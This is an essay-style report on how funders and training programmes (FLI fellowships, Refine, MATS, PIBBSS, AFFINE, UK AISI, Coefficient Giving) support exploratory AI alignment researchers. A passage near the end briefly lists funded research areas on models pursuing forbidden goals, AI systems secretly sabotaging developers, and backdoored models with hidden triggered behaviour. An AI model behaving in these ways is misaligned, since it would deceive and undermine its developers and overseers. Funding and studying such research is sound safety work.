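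Under the same theory, a funder should commit in advance to keep paying after a poor start, even if it would later prefer to stop. Pierre Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." A newcomer can't easily believe this of a fund that refused to renew her friend's grant after six months with little to show, regardless of the fund's stated policy.

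### Length without a secure job

Newer evidence is less encouraging. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes two thought experiments in a nationally representative survey of academic researchers. In the first, researchers said how a hypothetical grant, with its terms varied at random, would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not other researchers, more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. All these effects were small.

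The result about tenure makes sense, because a tenured professor whose five-year project fails still has her job, while an independent researcher whose two-year project fails has no job and nothing to put on her CV. A longer grant may therefore not make the independent researcher much bolder. Adam Shimi's complaint that there was no plan for funding people over the long term is about the same problem. HHMI's two extra years of support after a failed renewal are a partial substitute for tenure, and a small funder could offer a smaller version, such as six months of notice pay. On a two-year grant of $120,000, that would cost an extra $30,000, and only for people whose grants the funder didn't renew.

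In the second thought experiment, the researchers were very unwilling to accept less money in return for a longer grant. An independent researcher might answer differently, because her grant is her salary and when it ends she can't pay the rent. Many academics are paid by a university and use grants to run their research. Still, a funder should be careful about spreading a year's money over two years on the assumption that this gives a researcher more freedom.

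These were answers to hypothetical questions, and people may not know how a grant would change their behavior. But *Money, Time, and Grant Design* suggests that a grant's terms affect who applies more than how recipients behave. If so, much of the benefit of a two-year grant could come from people with odd ideas that take a long time to develop, who would never have applied for a six-month one.

### Whether the PhD already does this

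In May 2024 MATS published *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, based on interviews about the kinds of people safety teams need. The comments turned into a long argument about people those teams might never hire. A Manifund regrantor, apparently Ryan Kidd, one of the post's co-authors, said that funding a bright young person for three years, without a plan and with little evaluation, sounded a lot like funding more exploratory PhDs. He said he would consider funding some himself.

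A PhD offers much of what the two-year proposal calls for. According to a description the regrantor quoted, a student gets three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, which is enough time to try two or more risky agendas, and can work on almost anything if the adviser is hands-off. Students also get some mentorship, which advisers have a reason to provide because universities judge them partly by how well their students do. Having to publish teaches students to explain and defend their work to machine-learning researchers.

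Even with far more money to give, the regrantor wasn't sure that no-strings stipends of one to three years were right for people without mentorship, useful feedback, support and, where necessary, access to the most capable models. He also asked why MIRI didn't offer young researchers a stipend and mentorship. Someone who did not speak for MIRI replied that MIRI seemed to think almost no existing research offered much hope. That is a serious obstacle, since some of the people best qualified to mentor this work may not believe in it enough to try.

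A critic replied that an exploratory PhD would suit only students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their funder and adviser, and that it might even be unethical to put a young person in that position. The regrantor thought that promising funding in advance would reduce the pressure, and that a student worried about drifting from her priorities could work from an AI safety office in a city such as Berkeley, Boston or London. Both measures would help, but her adviser would still decide when her thesis was good enough.

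The critic looked through a list of academics interested in AI existential safety and knew something about roughly a dozen of them. The critic guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" would happily support a student who was really exploring, and asked for more evidence either way. David Krueger, who leads a research group on AI safety, accounted for about 0.7 of that estimate. Supportive professors also have to tell students that they would support such exploration, and the critic thought that perhaps one did, or none.

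Another participant was a little more generous and would have recommended three or four people on the list, if they agreed at the start that the aim was exploration and that the student could publish little or nothing. About ten more seemed possible but probably not good choices. This participant admired Krueger's lab but thought it highly unlikely to find new approaches to the core problems, partly because an exploratory student there would be surrounded by people doing other things. The participant guessed that good answers to only five or ten of the 213 research problems on a published list might lead to meaningful progress on the core problems.

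These are two people's impressions, formed partly from web pages, and both people started from a particular view of which problems are core. Someone who expects today's methods to carry over would count many more of the 213. The participant's comparison of machine learning with physics also depends on such a view. Professors could train a future Einstein if alignment were at the stage of Newtonian physics, but they may mostly teach her to extend the wrong theory if it is still at the stage of Aristotle's physics, as the participant believed.

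Both critics, though, thought a student might do better in mathematics than in machine learning, and one also mentioned philosophy and linguistics. A logician who knows nothing about AI can check a student's proofs without having an opinion on which alignment problems matter. The student would get expert correction on technique and still be free to choose the question, provided the department accepts it as a thesis topic.

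The participant conceded that a PhD may still be sensible for the student because few other routes offer several years of stable funding. This is also the main weakness of the case against the PhD, because critics were comparing the PhD with a better environment that did not yet exist.

### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, came up repeatedly in the debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, launched it in 2021. The fellowship originally offered $40,000 a year plus $10,000 for research costs to people starting a PhD in 2022, according to the *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley.

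As of October 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is taking no applications for its PhD fellowship this autumn while it reassesses the programme, and it has no timeline to share (FLI, *Technical PhD Fellowships*). The pause also covers its other fellowships (FLI, *Fellowships*). The last call for PhD applications closed on 21 November 2025.

In that call FLI still offered $40,000 a year in the US, the UK and Canada, and by then it also paid tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. Students already in a PhD could apply if they had no other funding for this research. Granted AI's *FLI AI Safety Grants* reproduces the detailed conditions:

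- The applicant must have a place on a PhD programme, and every adviser she has must confirm that they will support her work on AI existential safety. For first-year students, one willing professor is enough.
- If she changes adviser, the new one must give the same confirmation for the funding to continue.
- Her research statement, of up to three pages, must include "a technical specification of the proposed research" and explain how the work would reduce existential risk.
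- Each summer she sends in a progress report of about one page, to show that she is still eligible.

The length and the reporting are excellent by the standards of the two-year proposal. Five years is more than twice the proposed minimum, and recipients can write the one-page report without having published anything. FLI was stricter with the matching postdoctoral fellowship, which ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* describes as three years of funding, renewed annually if progress is satisfactory.

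The trouble comes earlier, in the conditions for getting the fellowship. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI* called the application for an earlier round "very inclusive", and it was open to applicants and universities anywhere in the world. But a researcher outside academia must first get into it, and one with an unconventional approach must find a professor willing to back that approach. The critic thought that even a professor's confirmation was weak protection, because academics have a reason to promise support when it brings them a funded student.

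The critic accepted that requiring a supportive adviser was reasonable, but found the requirement for a technical specification baffling, because nobody can yet specify this kind of research. FLI's own definition of eligible research, however, includes developing formalisms to analyse advanced AI and arguing that existing lists of technical problems are misguided. Someone who wants to work out what "goal" should mean, or to show that a popular agenda rests on a mistake, is therefore eligible, but she might not realise it when she reads "technical specification". FLI could have fixed this by asking applicants to describe their question and what they would try first.

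The critic suggested that funders describe the purpose of a PhD grant as "new approaches to core problems in AGI alignment". They would also say that journals, conferences and professors can't judge success, because no academic structure aims to solve those problems. A student could still try to produce work that academics like, but she should understand that the funder was paying for something else.

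This wording would reassure a student who was unsure whether she could explore, but it wouldn't bind her adviser, who will see her far more often than FLI does. The wording is also too sweeping, because a good theorem might both impress mathematicians and help with alignment. An agreement signed by the student and the adviser that sets a low number of expected papers would protect her better. The funder could also ask former students in confidence whether the adviser kept to it.

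FLI's list of award-holders gives some idea of what the fellowship has paid for. Nine of the 17 people on it were at Berkeley or Oxford, and someone who helped review one year's applications noticed that most came from a handful of universities. Nearly all the publications listed as results concern existing language models, including ways to break their safeguards and the limits of training them on human feedback. That fits the critics' prediction, but the list covers only a few of the fellows and would omit exploration that never became a paper. There are also exceptions, such as Caspar Oesterheld, a fellow at Carnegie Mellon who works on decision theory and game theory, far from benchmark results.

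Another condition of the FLI fellowship affects fellows whose research fails. Fellows must pledge to give half their gross pay to charity if they join a company that FLI considers to be racing towards human-level AI without pushing for strong regulation. The pledge names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and applies to jobs taken within two years of finishing the fellowship. FLI wants a research community free of financial conflicts of interest, which is a fair aim. But a safety job at one of these companies is an obvious fallback for a student whose theory came to nothing, and the pledge makes it less attractive. HHMI, by contrast, gave researchers who failed two extra years of money.

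### Isolation, supervision and unusual ideas

A researcher working alone may miss a mistake that a good critic would catch, while a supervised one may give up her question for one her adviser can assess. Suppose a researcher working alone has a two-in-three chance of wasting her grant on an avoidable mistake, and a supervised one always avoids such mistakes but keeps her original question with probability p. If only work on that question counts, supervision is better when p is more than one in three.

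If 1.5 professors in a dozen are supportive, as the critic guesses, p is about one in eight for a student who picks an adviser at random, and she would do better alone. If she finds one of the three or four whom the other participant would recommend, p might be 70% or 80%, and she should take the PhD. The two-in-three and 70% figures are both invented. Still, the gap between a random adviser and a well-chosen one is large enough that a funder might do more good by introducing students to the right professors than by arguing about whether PhDs are a good idea.

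The calculation also leaves out what the supervised student does if she drops her question. She may produce useful empirical work and will probably have a degree at the end, which is worth a lot to her and something to the field. The isolated researcher who fails may have neither. This difference matters to the person taking the risk, even if a funder that cares only about the core problems can discount it.

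Much of the disagreement comes from not separating two parts of supervision, criticising the work and having power over the researcher. An adviser does both, with power over a student through the thesis, the reference letters and often the money. HHMI's reviewers criticised the science in detail and could eventually end an appointment, but they didn't choose the scientist's next experiment. The LessWrong commenter's proposed year of light mentorship would work similarly, with a mentor who raises objections that the researcher is free to reject.

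Mentoring can't be fully separated from renewal decisions, because the mentor knows the most about how the researcher's thinking has developed. The second reader who guards against favouritism when a mentor selects people could also decide on renewals, but would have to accept that a researcher who showed her first two ideas fail has done a good year's work.

How much criticism a researcher needs also depends on where she is. Someone who shares an office in Berkeley with people who like to criticize arguments may get enough from them. A self-taught researcher in a city with no AI safety community won't, and a stipend alone would probably serve her worst. At $100 an hour, 52 hours of light mentorship a year would add $5,200 to a $60,000 stipend, or less than 9%. Finding a mentor who has the time and doesn't mind disagreement is harder for the funder than covering that expense.

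## Programmes that set out to produce researchers with new approaches

Anyone who distrusts the PhD for this kind of work has to offer a better alternative, and since 2021 several people have tried to build one. A funder can treat their programmes as rough trials of whether the right newcomers, given some freedom, will come up with new approaches. None had a comparison group, and most of the evidence about results comes from the people who ran them.

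| Programme | Length | Who takes part | Who guides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | Three months in 2022 | Five people chosen for unusual ways of thinking | One generalist mentor |
| MATS | Ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension | Newcomers who suit a particular mentor | An established researcher |
| PIBBSS | One summer | Mainly academics from other fields | A mentor matched to the fellow |
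| AFFINE | One month in 2026 | Thirty people, preferably new to alignment | Mostly each other |

### Refine

Refine had the boldest aim. Adam Shimi, who had complained to Leong about the lack of long-term funding, ran it at Conjecture, an AI alignment company. He wanted more conceptual researchers, who work out what the alignment problem is and how it might be solved. He thought none of the existing approaches would be enough, and that the field needed people to try many more.

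In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi blamed the shortage partly on mentorship. Newcomers who learn from an established researcher absorb that researcher's assumptions about what the problem is and then find it hard to see the problem any other way, while those who work alone get almost no feedback. Others never start because they believe, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they must first master mathematics, machine learning or the whole alignment literature.

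The Long-Term Future Fund paid for a first cohort of five, who received a stipend, travel and housing from August to October 2022. Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", then for those with access to strange ideas, and only then for those who understood alignment. The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each proposed an idea, went through its assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and either developed it further or wrote it up and started another. Shimi did the mentoring himself because he hoped that a generalist who could see some value in almost any approach would pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist.

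Shimi assessed the programme in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, a few weeks after the cohort finished. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from established approaches. Another was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this 0 out of 5 against the original aim and planned no second cohort.

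Shimi was happy with much else. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. They all said that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants had finished with a deep understanding of the problem, although others were negative. That understanding can't all be credited to Refine, since four of the five had already worked on alignment or thought about it a lot before they arrived.

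Five established researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had also agreed in advance to look at some of the output and say whether it excited them. Shimi's retrospective doesn't report their individual verdicts, which would have been better evidence than the founder's own score.

Shimi gave three explanations for the result, starting with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so he got applicants who resembled each other. The cohort looked varied, with four people from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, but Shimi said there was no way it would have included a linguist or a sociologist.

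He also thought he should have selected harder for the traits participants needed to do independent work straight after the programme: wanting to start at once, coping with the emotional and financial strain, generating their own ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these, but everyone fell short on at least one.

His other explanation was the programme itself, where most of the time went on feedback and on discussing two of Shimi's own frameworks. He later wished he had set more exercises, encouraged participants to criticise existing accounts of alignment early on, and given them a brief overview of the whole field. I find this the most revealing of the three explanations, because Shimi had designed Refine to protect newcomers from a mentor's assumptions, and then his own ideas took up much of the teaching. Any mentor has to talk about something, and a generalist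 may have as many assumptions as a specialist.

Five people are too few to show which explanation is right, or even that Refine worked badly. If each participant had a 10% chance of forming a radically new agenda, there would be a 59% chance that all five failed. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about a third. The result is strong evidence only against success rates of about 45% or more, which surely nobody expected.

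One LessWrong commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Joe Collman, thought Shimi had been too harsh. He expected very few new directions even from a programme that did everything right, and thought the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. He also thought Refine was clearly too short. Another commenter guessed that conceptual work takes ten times as long to get going, which would mean two and a half years instead of three months.

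That commenter proposed a different test, in which established alignment thinkers judge whether participants are well on the way to promising new directions. This is fairer to slow work, but it relies on the judgement of people who may not recognise a direction very different from their own.

Tamsin Leake, one of the five, later founded Orthogonal, a small group that works on agent foundations. She might have done so without the programme, but a count of results taken a few weeks after the programme would have missed it.

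Shimi came to doubt the aim as well. He thought that training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what someone must do to solve alignment, to the next generation. He had a plan for tackling that question himself at Conjecture, so running a training programme seemed a poor use of his time. But he also wrote that passing the question on might have been his best decision if he'd had no ideas or plans of his own. His reasons for stopping are good ones for a researcher with a plan, but they are much less useful to most funders, who don't have one.

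### MATS and the move to apprenticeship

Shimi was also more willing to stop because MATS was by then training conceptual researchers on a larger scale. A participant in MATS's 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later rounds. They had found that helpful, but didn't know whether the organisers had intended it. Later rounds matched each newcomer with one mentor. Before Refine began, Shimi had called this approach an "accelerated PhD" because it produces researchers for existing agendas.

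Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, largely agrees with this description. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he says that MATS chooses people to fit mentors' preferences rather than for their original research ideas, and mainly teaches scientific and engineering skills. He estimates that about half the research MATS supports is basic, including some agent foundations, and half is applied.

Kidd distinguishes "Iterators", who make steady progress through experiments, from "Connectors", who link new theory with experiments and sometimes start whole research agendas. He isn't surprised that most people in MATS are Iterators. A Connector would ideally have 12 to 24 months of training, and few employers want to hire one, but others often build organisations around the few who succeed.

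MATS has a good record at getting people into the field. By its own count in 2025, about 80% of those who had finished before that year were working on AI safety, and about 10% had co-founded a safety organisation or team. But MATS picks people whom established researchers want to work with, and many of them would probably have found a way in without it. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much difference the programme makes. Employment is also weak evidence of new approaches, because the figure includes people who join a large team to run its experiments as well as people who start a new line of research.

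Critics worry that a programme built around the job market will reinforce whatever the field already does. One asked readers to imagine 10,000 researchers working on interpretability and 10 on agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and ready-made projects would be in interpretability, so a programme that trained people for vacancies would send almost everyone there, regardless of what solving the problem required. More recent MATS research on the field's talent needs still draws mainly on team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers, who know what they want to hire for.

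Kidd answered that MATS would support novel ideas when it could, "but we aren't Refine". This was a practical position, because someone MATS trains for work that nobody will pay for leaves with no job and no grant, and a ten-week programme can't fix that. His critic replied that MATS should use its influence to press funders to change their priorities. Kidd had less freedom than this suggests, since MATS depends on funders too. But he controlled a budget as a Manifund regrantor, and said he would consider funding a new version of Refine.

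### PIBBSS and researchers from other fields

Kidd used that budget to give PIBBSS the $25,000 described earlier. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, although many people still use the initials. Nora Ammann co-founded it in 2021 and led it until June 2024. The organisation is based on the idea that people who study intelligent behaviour in other systems may notice things about AI that computer scientists miss.

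The researchers these programmes choose usually have conventional credentials and an unconventional approach. At PIBBSS, a group of alumni, mentors and others who know the organisation well reads each applicant's CV and letter of motivation. Those who pass write a research proposal as a trial task, then go through interviews and mentor matching. PIBBSS raised its standards as it became more popular, so the number who passed the first stage stayed the same for two years. It chooses its affiliates, who get longer support, mostly by word of mouth and a strong research record. Someone with no degree or contacts would find this selection process at least as hard to get through as most academic competitions.

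One mentor defended PIBBSS as a place for people who might not get into MATS. He argued that a programme that accepts only the top tenth of applicants by competence is less likely to admit the tenth with the most unusual backgrounds. By that reasoning, PIBBSS should be careful about raising its admission standards. Shimi also noted that even PIBBSS had trouble attracting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

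Kidd thought that PIBBSS had a decent record of helping experienced academics turn their skills to AI safety. He named three examples:

- Adam Shai applied computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what a system must keep track of to predict what comes next, to the inner workings of AI models.
- Martín Soto worked on a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.
- Gabriel Weil studied how the law of civil liability could make AI companies pay for harms their systems might cause.

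This is a wide range for one small organisation, but Kidd picked these cases as highlights and didn't say how many fellows produced nothing of note. Ammann considered Shai's work a great example of what PIBBSS could do, but noted that his ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them. Helping someone develop an approach is easier than getting a newcomer to think of one.

Kidd wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, whom PIBBSS could supply. He hadn't examined how PIBBSS selected applicants, and encouraged it to publish its methods so that others could comment. He gave the minimum the project would accept because he thought his grant would make only a modest difference to an organisation with a large budget. He based his decision mostly on past results and on respect for people he knew there. A regrantor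 with more time could have asked for a list of every past fellow and what each had done since.

His main worry was that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability, which might be easier to fund, when the field needed a home for "weird ideas". Ammann's reply contains some of the best evidence in this area, because she judged her own programme by its research and not by how much people had enjoyed it. After the first two years, she wasn't entirely happy with what it had produced. She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects produce nothing useful because the researchers had no contact with real systems, and so couldn't tell where to go next or whether they were making progress.

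Ammann still wanted ambitious theory, but wanted it to make testable predictions. PIBBSS therefore began to include some fellows with a background in experimental machine learning. She favoured having them make up 10 to 15% of a cohort, partly because they improved the discussions, and said she would begin to worry above 20%.

Lucas Teixeira, the research director, went further and advocated quick feedback from current AI systems. Adam Scholl asked him whether PIBBSS would have admitted researchers like Darwin, Carnot (a founder of thermodynamics) or Shannon (the creator of information theory), since none of them seemed to depend much on immediate feedback. Teixeira said yes. He thought Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from the practical engineering of their day, and that the summer fellowship was designed to take bigger risks than the affiliate scheme.

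PIBBSS may have changed its strategy because it found that theory goes better alongside experiments, or because it drifted towards work that outsiders find easy to judge. Ammann's account makes the first explanation more believable, because she was dissatisfied with particular projects and could say what they had lacked. Still, if no existing system resembles the one a theory describes, an experiment on today's models may test something other than the theory, and a fellow who needs a testable prediction will be tempted to choose an easier theory.

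A commenter doubted that this research would work as the hedge Kidd wanted, because AI companies would probably keep using easier methods that assume gradual progress, leaving the better theory unused if progress was sudden. Kidd thought foundational work would matter most if AI development stalled, or if governments halted work on superintelligence while early AI systems worked on alignment under human supervision. The commenter found the second case more persuasive because it would need people able to check the AI systems' work.

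### AFFINE

Mateusz Bagiński, a former PIBBSS fellow, set up AFFINE, the newest of these programmes. It held a seminar on aligning AI far more capable than humans at a country house near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its organisers believe that status and money in AI safety go to legible work, and that most training programmes want results within months. They argue that in a field that hasn't settled its basic questions, researchers can reliably produce legible work that quickly only by accepting somebody's framing too early. They wanted to give participants a place to work without that pressure.

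AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a proposal on Manifund, sought funding for a month-long programme. It would cost $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of the thirty people who eventually took part, and a private funder had covered it by 16 February. Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers who supported the proposal, often got the sense from MATS graduates that they hadn't heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. That is one person's impression, but it explains why some people wanted another programme when MATS already existed.

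Before the seminar started, the organisers said that the project would very likely "fail", in the sense that nobody would produce clearly promising research. The failure they would regret was if nobody came to understand the problem deeply. It was sensible to say this in advance, but they didn't say how anyone would check for that understanding, so it would be hard to tell if the project had fallen short.

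Some sympathetic readers had doubts. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, said that he seldom got people to seriously attempt the hard part. They picked a more manageable problem or studied more mathematics instead, because a subject like linear algebra may be difficult but it is clear how to learn it. He feared that a month of learning about existing ideas would give participants another way to avoid the hard part. Bagiński replied that people who know the existing ideas also know which approaches have failed and why. He added that the organisers would try to teach the skills Mayer had in mind, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them.

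Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned AFFINE's plan to select decent team players who would care about saving the world if they thought extinction was likely. He thought that requiring team players could rule out some of the most interesting candidates, and that requiring people to care about saving the world favoured those whose motives make them worse at open-ended theory. One organiser replied that they meant to exclude only people who were recklessly disruptive or too sure of themselves to listen, and to keep "the weird genius with odd social norms". That is a good intention, but interviewers need skill to tell such a genius from the people they mean to exclude.

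AFFINE's call for applicants, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, was aimed particularly at people who had not yet studied alignment in depth. One applicant with some experience of programming and natural science complained about being rejected, having expected the seminar to start from zero. The applicant wondered whether leaving out a CV was the reason, but nobody confirmed this. AFFINE later opened an online version as well because of an influx of applications.

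At the seminar, participants learned mainly by teaching each other. The organisers built an app where people could list topics they were willing to explain, and mentors gave talks and individual advice. Good mentors are scarce, and the organisers also thought that following one mentor discourages the independence they were looking for. Shimi had the same worry, and Refine responded by relying on one generalist. AFFINE instead had nineteen mentors, some visiting only briefly, and left most of the work to the participants.

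The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned. AFFINE reports that participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on anything empirical or anything they could make much headway on in a month, and that they only had to look in the right kind of direction. The organisers believe this worked, though they admit that they can't measure it and point instead to the number of whiteboards people filled.

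Participants had good reason to be suspicious of what the organisers said about output. According to the call, if funding allowed, about ten of the most promising people would go on to a year-long fellowship, and AFFINE would choose them partly for how well they collaborated. Anyone who hoped for a place was therefore being assessed all month. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who supported the proposal, had warned that participants might feel obliged to have results if they had to present what they had learned. He suggested making it clear to everyone that a presentation could earn full credit by describing a basic question, the speaker's attempts to think about it, and why the obvious answers were unsatisfying.

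A month after the seminar, participants on average rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. They were still in touch with an average of about seven people they had met there. Some participants who wanted to work on policy or public communication told the organisers that the theory seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance.

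These ratings are very good for a conference but are weak evidence about research. A month is too short to know anything about long-term productivity, and people who have just spent four enjoyable weeks with new friends will tend to rate them highly. All five of Refine's participants would have highly recommended it, yet it produced none of the radically new agendas Shimi had hoped for. The AFFINE organisers themselves warn that one can fool oneself by staring at the numbers. Better evidence would come from asking outside researchers, in a year or two, to read what the participants have written about the problem without telling them who attended.

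Much may also depend on the year-long fellowship that was supposed to follow the seminar. Benson-Tilsen had urged donors to fund at least its cheapest version, for about $60,000 more, because learning to approach the alignment problem probably takes several years and the seminar's benefits might otherwise be partly wasted. The full version would have brought the total to $1.6 million. The private funder paid only for the month-long seminar. By the time of its later funding request, AFFINE had scheduled a second seminar for January and still described a longer fellowship as something it would like to start. The organisers asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage while they planned, and were discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS.

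If the January seminar again attracts more good applicants than it can take, AFFINE could fill the last places by lottery. This would give one of these programmes a comparison group for the first time.

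## How grant-makers show what they are willing to fund

A funder that wants unusual applications has to convince strangers that it really wants them. AFFINE's organisers had trouble convincing even people staying in the same country house, and most funders have only a website to do this with. Someone with an odd idea and no track record has to decide whether to spend two weeks on an application based on that website and whatever she can find out about past grants.

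### Why some statements persuade

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals something other people can't observe directly. Michael Spence published the standard model in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can be evidence of ability even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

The same reasoning applies to funders. Suppose some funders are open, meaning that they would fund a strange two-year project, while others are cautious but want to seem open. Seeming open is worth B to either kind, perhaps because it improves their reputation. An action that costs an open funder c₁ and a cautious one c₂ separates them if c₁ < B < c₂, because only open funders gain by taking it.

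Open and cautious funders will both publish a sentence such as "we welcome unconventional ideas", because doing so takes almost no money or effort. A $60,000 grant to an unknown researcher is stronger evidence that a funder is open. An open funder would think the money was well spent, while a cautious one would think most of it was wasted and might have to explain the waste to its board.

As an invented example, suppose an applicant starts out thinking that one funder in five is open. If 90% of open funders and 80% of cautious ones publish the friendly sentence, reading it raises her estimate that a given funder is open from 20% to only 22%. If 60% of open funders and 5% of cautious ones have publicly funded someone like her, finding such a grant raises her estimate from 20% to 75%.

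Suppose a grant would be worth $20,000 more to her than her next-best option, and she has a 15% chance of getting one from an open funder and no chance with a cautious one. Applying is worth about $660 to her after reading the sentence and $2,250 after finding the grant. If the application takes $1,000 worth of her time, she will apply only if she has found the grant.

The table roughly ranks the ways a funder can show openness, from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

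| Channel | What a cautious funder would lose by imitating an open one |
|---|---|
| General statement of openness | Almost nothing |
| Eligibility rules | Time spent rejecting extra applicants |
| List of research areas | Some flexibility, if people expect it to fund what it listed |
| Application questions | Information it would like to use, such as a CV or a detailed plan |
| Payment terms | Money, when someone it paid in advance produces nothing |
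| Published grants with reasons | The whole grant, and some reputation if the grant looks foolish |
| Visible refusals of credentialed but unoriginal proposals | The safe grants it most wants to make |

The details can change this order. For example, a newcomer learns little about her own chances from a published grant to a famous professor with a strange idea.

A statement that takes no money or effort to make can still be informative if the funder has no reason to mislead. When a funder says that it doesn't want a certain kind of proposal, applicants should usually believe it, because a false statement would turn away work the funder wanted. A call for proposals is therefore more reliable about what it excludes than about what it welcomes.

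### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of other governments, companies and philanthropists. Researchers at any university, start-up, nonprofit or independent team in the world could apply for funding, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. It also lists "independent researcher" as a type of applicant, so someone working alone seems to have been eligible.

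A 24-year-old who wants two years to study what "goal" should mean would find this encouraging until she read the five assessment criteria. The innovation criterion helps her, because AISI wanted research that went beyond incremental improvements. But to show her project was feasible, she would need clearly defined objectives, a method and expected outcomes. AISI also wanted "clear, tangible outputs" and a team with the expertise, experience and track record to deliver them. She has only a good question and some ideas about where to start, and she can't tell how much failing the other criteria would count against her.

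The payment terms would worry her more. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient submits a report on milestones, and considers a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. That is harder for a person without savings than for a university, which can cover a salary while it waits. If she needs £3,000 a month and each payment arrives a month after the work, she must start with £6,000 to cover the first two months. At the end, AISI checks whether the project has achieved all the agreed outcomes. This check is a sensible way to protect public money, but it suits researchers who know at the start what they will find.

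AISI did offer each shortlisted applicant four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor". A cautious funder would be unlikely to copy this help, which takes up experts' time. It would be especially useful to someone who had never written a proposal, but she would first have to reach the shortlist, and the published timetable left only a week between the deadline and the first results.

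UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of all applications but 59% of the shortlist, so most of the rejections came before anyone got a sponsor. A week would have been very little time to look for promise in that many first-stage applications.

Support for the round totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 a project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* records grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. Even the smallest would fund one person for about a year, and the average better suits a team.

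AISI chose three projects to show the range of work it had funded. One belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Another, by Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, applies the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI. The third, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, aims to make AI training more predictable.

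These examples are good evidence that AISI will fund approaches from outside the usual alignment agendas, but they provide no evidence that it will fund people without credentials, since two of the economists hold named chairs. The three highlighted grants also don't show who received the other 57. Newcomers will still notice whom a funder chooses to highlight, but they would learn much more from a count of the winners who applied from outside any institution.

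AISI has also sent mixed messages about a second round. When it announced the winners of the first, it said that applications for the next round would open "this summer". Its project page now lists applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, with AISI expecting to run "further academic grant programs" instead. Anyone who spent the spring preparing for a second round has a reason to trust the next announcement less. The word "academic" may also put off people outside universities, whether or not AISI intends to exclude them.

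### Coefficient Giving and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, described 21 research areas in a call for technical AI safety proposals. It starred its favourites, put a dagger beside topics for which it had a high bar, and encouraged applicants who could choose between topics to avoid those with daggers. Few funders are this frank, and the daggers are believable because the funder had nothing to gain by discouraging work it wanted.

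The first four areas all have stars, and all involve experiments on language models:

- finding inputs that make a model competently pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid
- testing whether safeguards would stop AI systems that were secretly trying to sabotage their developers
- building and detecting models with hidden bad behaviour that only certain inputs trigger
- preventing a model's worst behaviour without having to train it on every input that causes trouble.

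Each area comes with eligibility criteria, features the funder would like to see and example projects. One example is to try to replicate a surprising published finding that a standard form of safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour and sometimes made it worse. A self-taught programmer who knew nobody in the field could build a proposal around that. Detailed lists like this make it easier for people without credentials to apply, as long as they want to work on something listed.

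Eligibility criteria and example projects are less useful to an applicant who wants to study goals. The list did include, further down, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and new long-shot approaches to aligning superintelligence, but a funder can't write criteria or examples for an approach nobody has thought of yet.

The way the funder writes these lists adds to the difficulty. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a training placement with the funder's team, says that drafting part of a future call usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outsiders. This method is careful, but it will mostly find problems that others have already written about.

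The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. It considers proposals that people send in and also approaches researchers to interest them in neglected work. A private approach may be the most persuasive signal to the researcher who receives it, but nobody else learns that the funder was willing to support the work.

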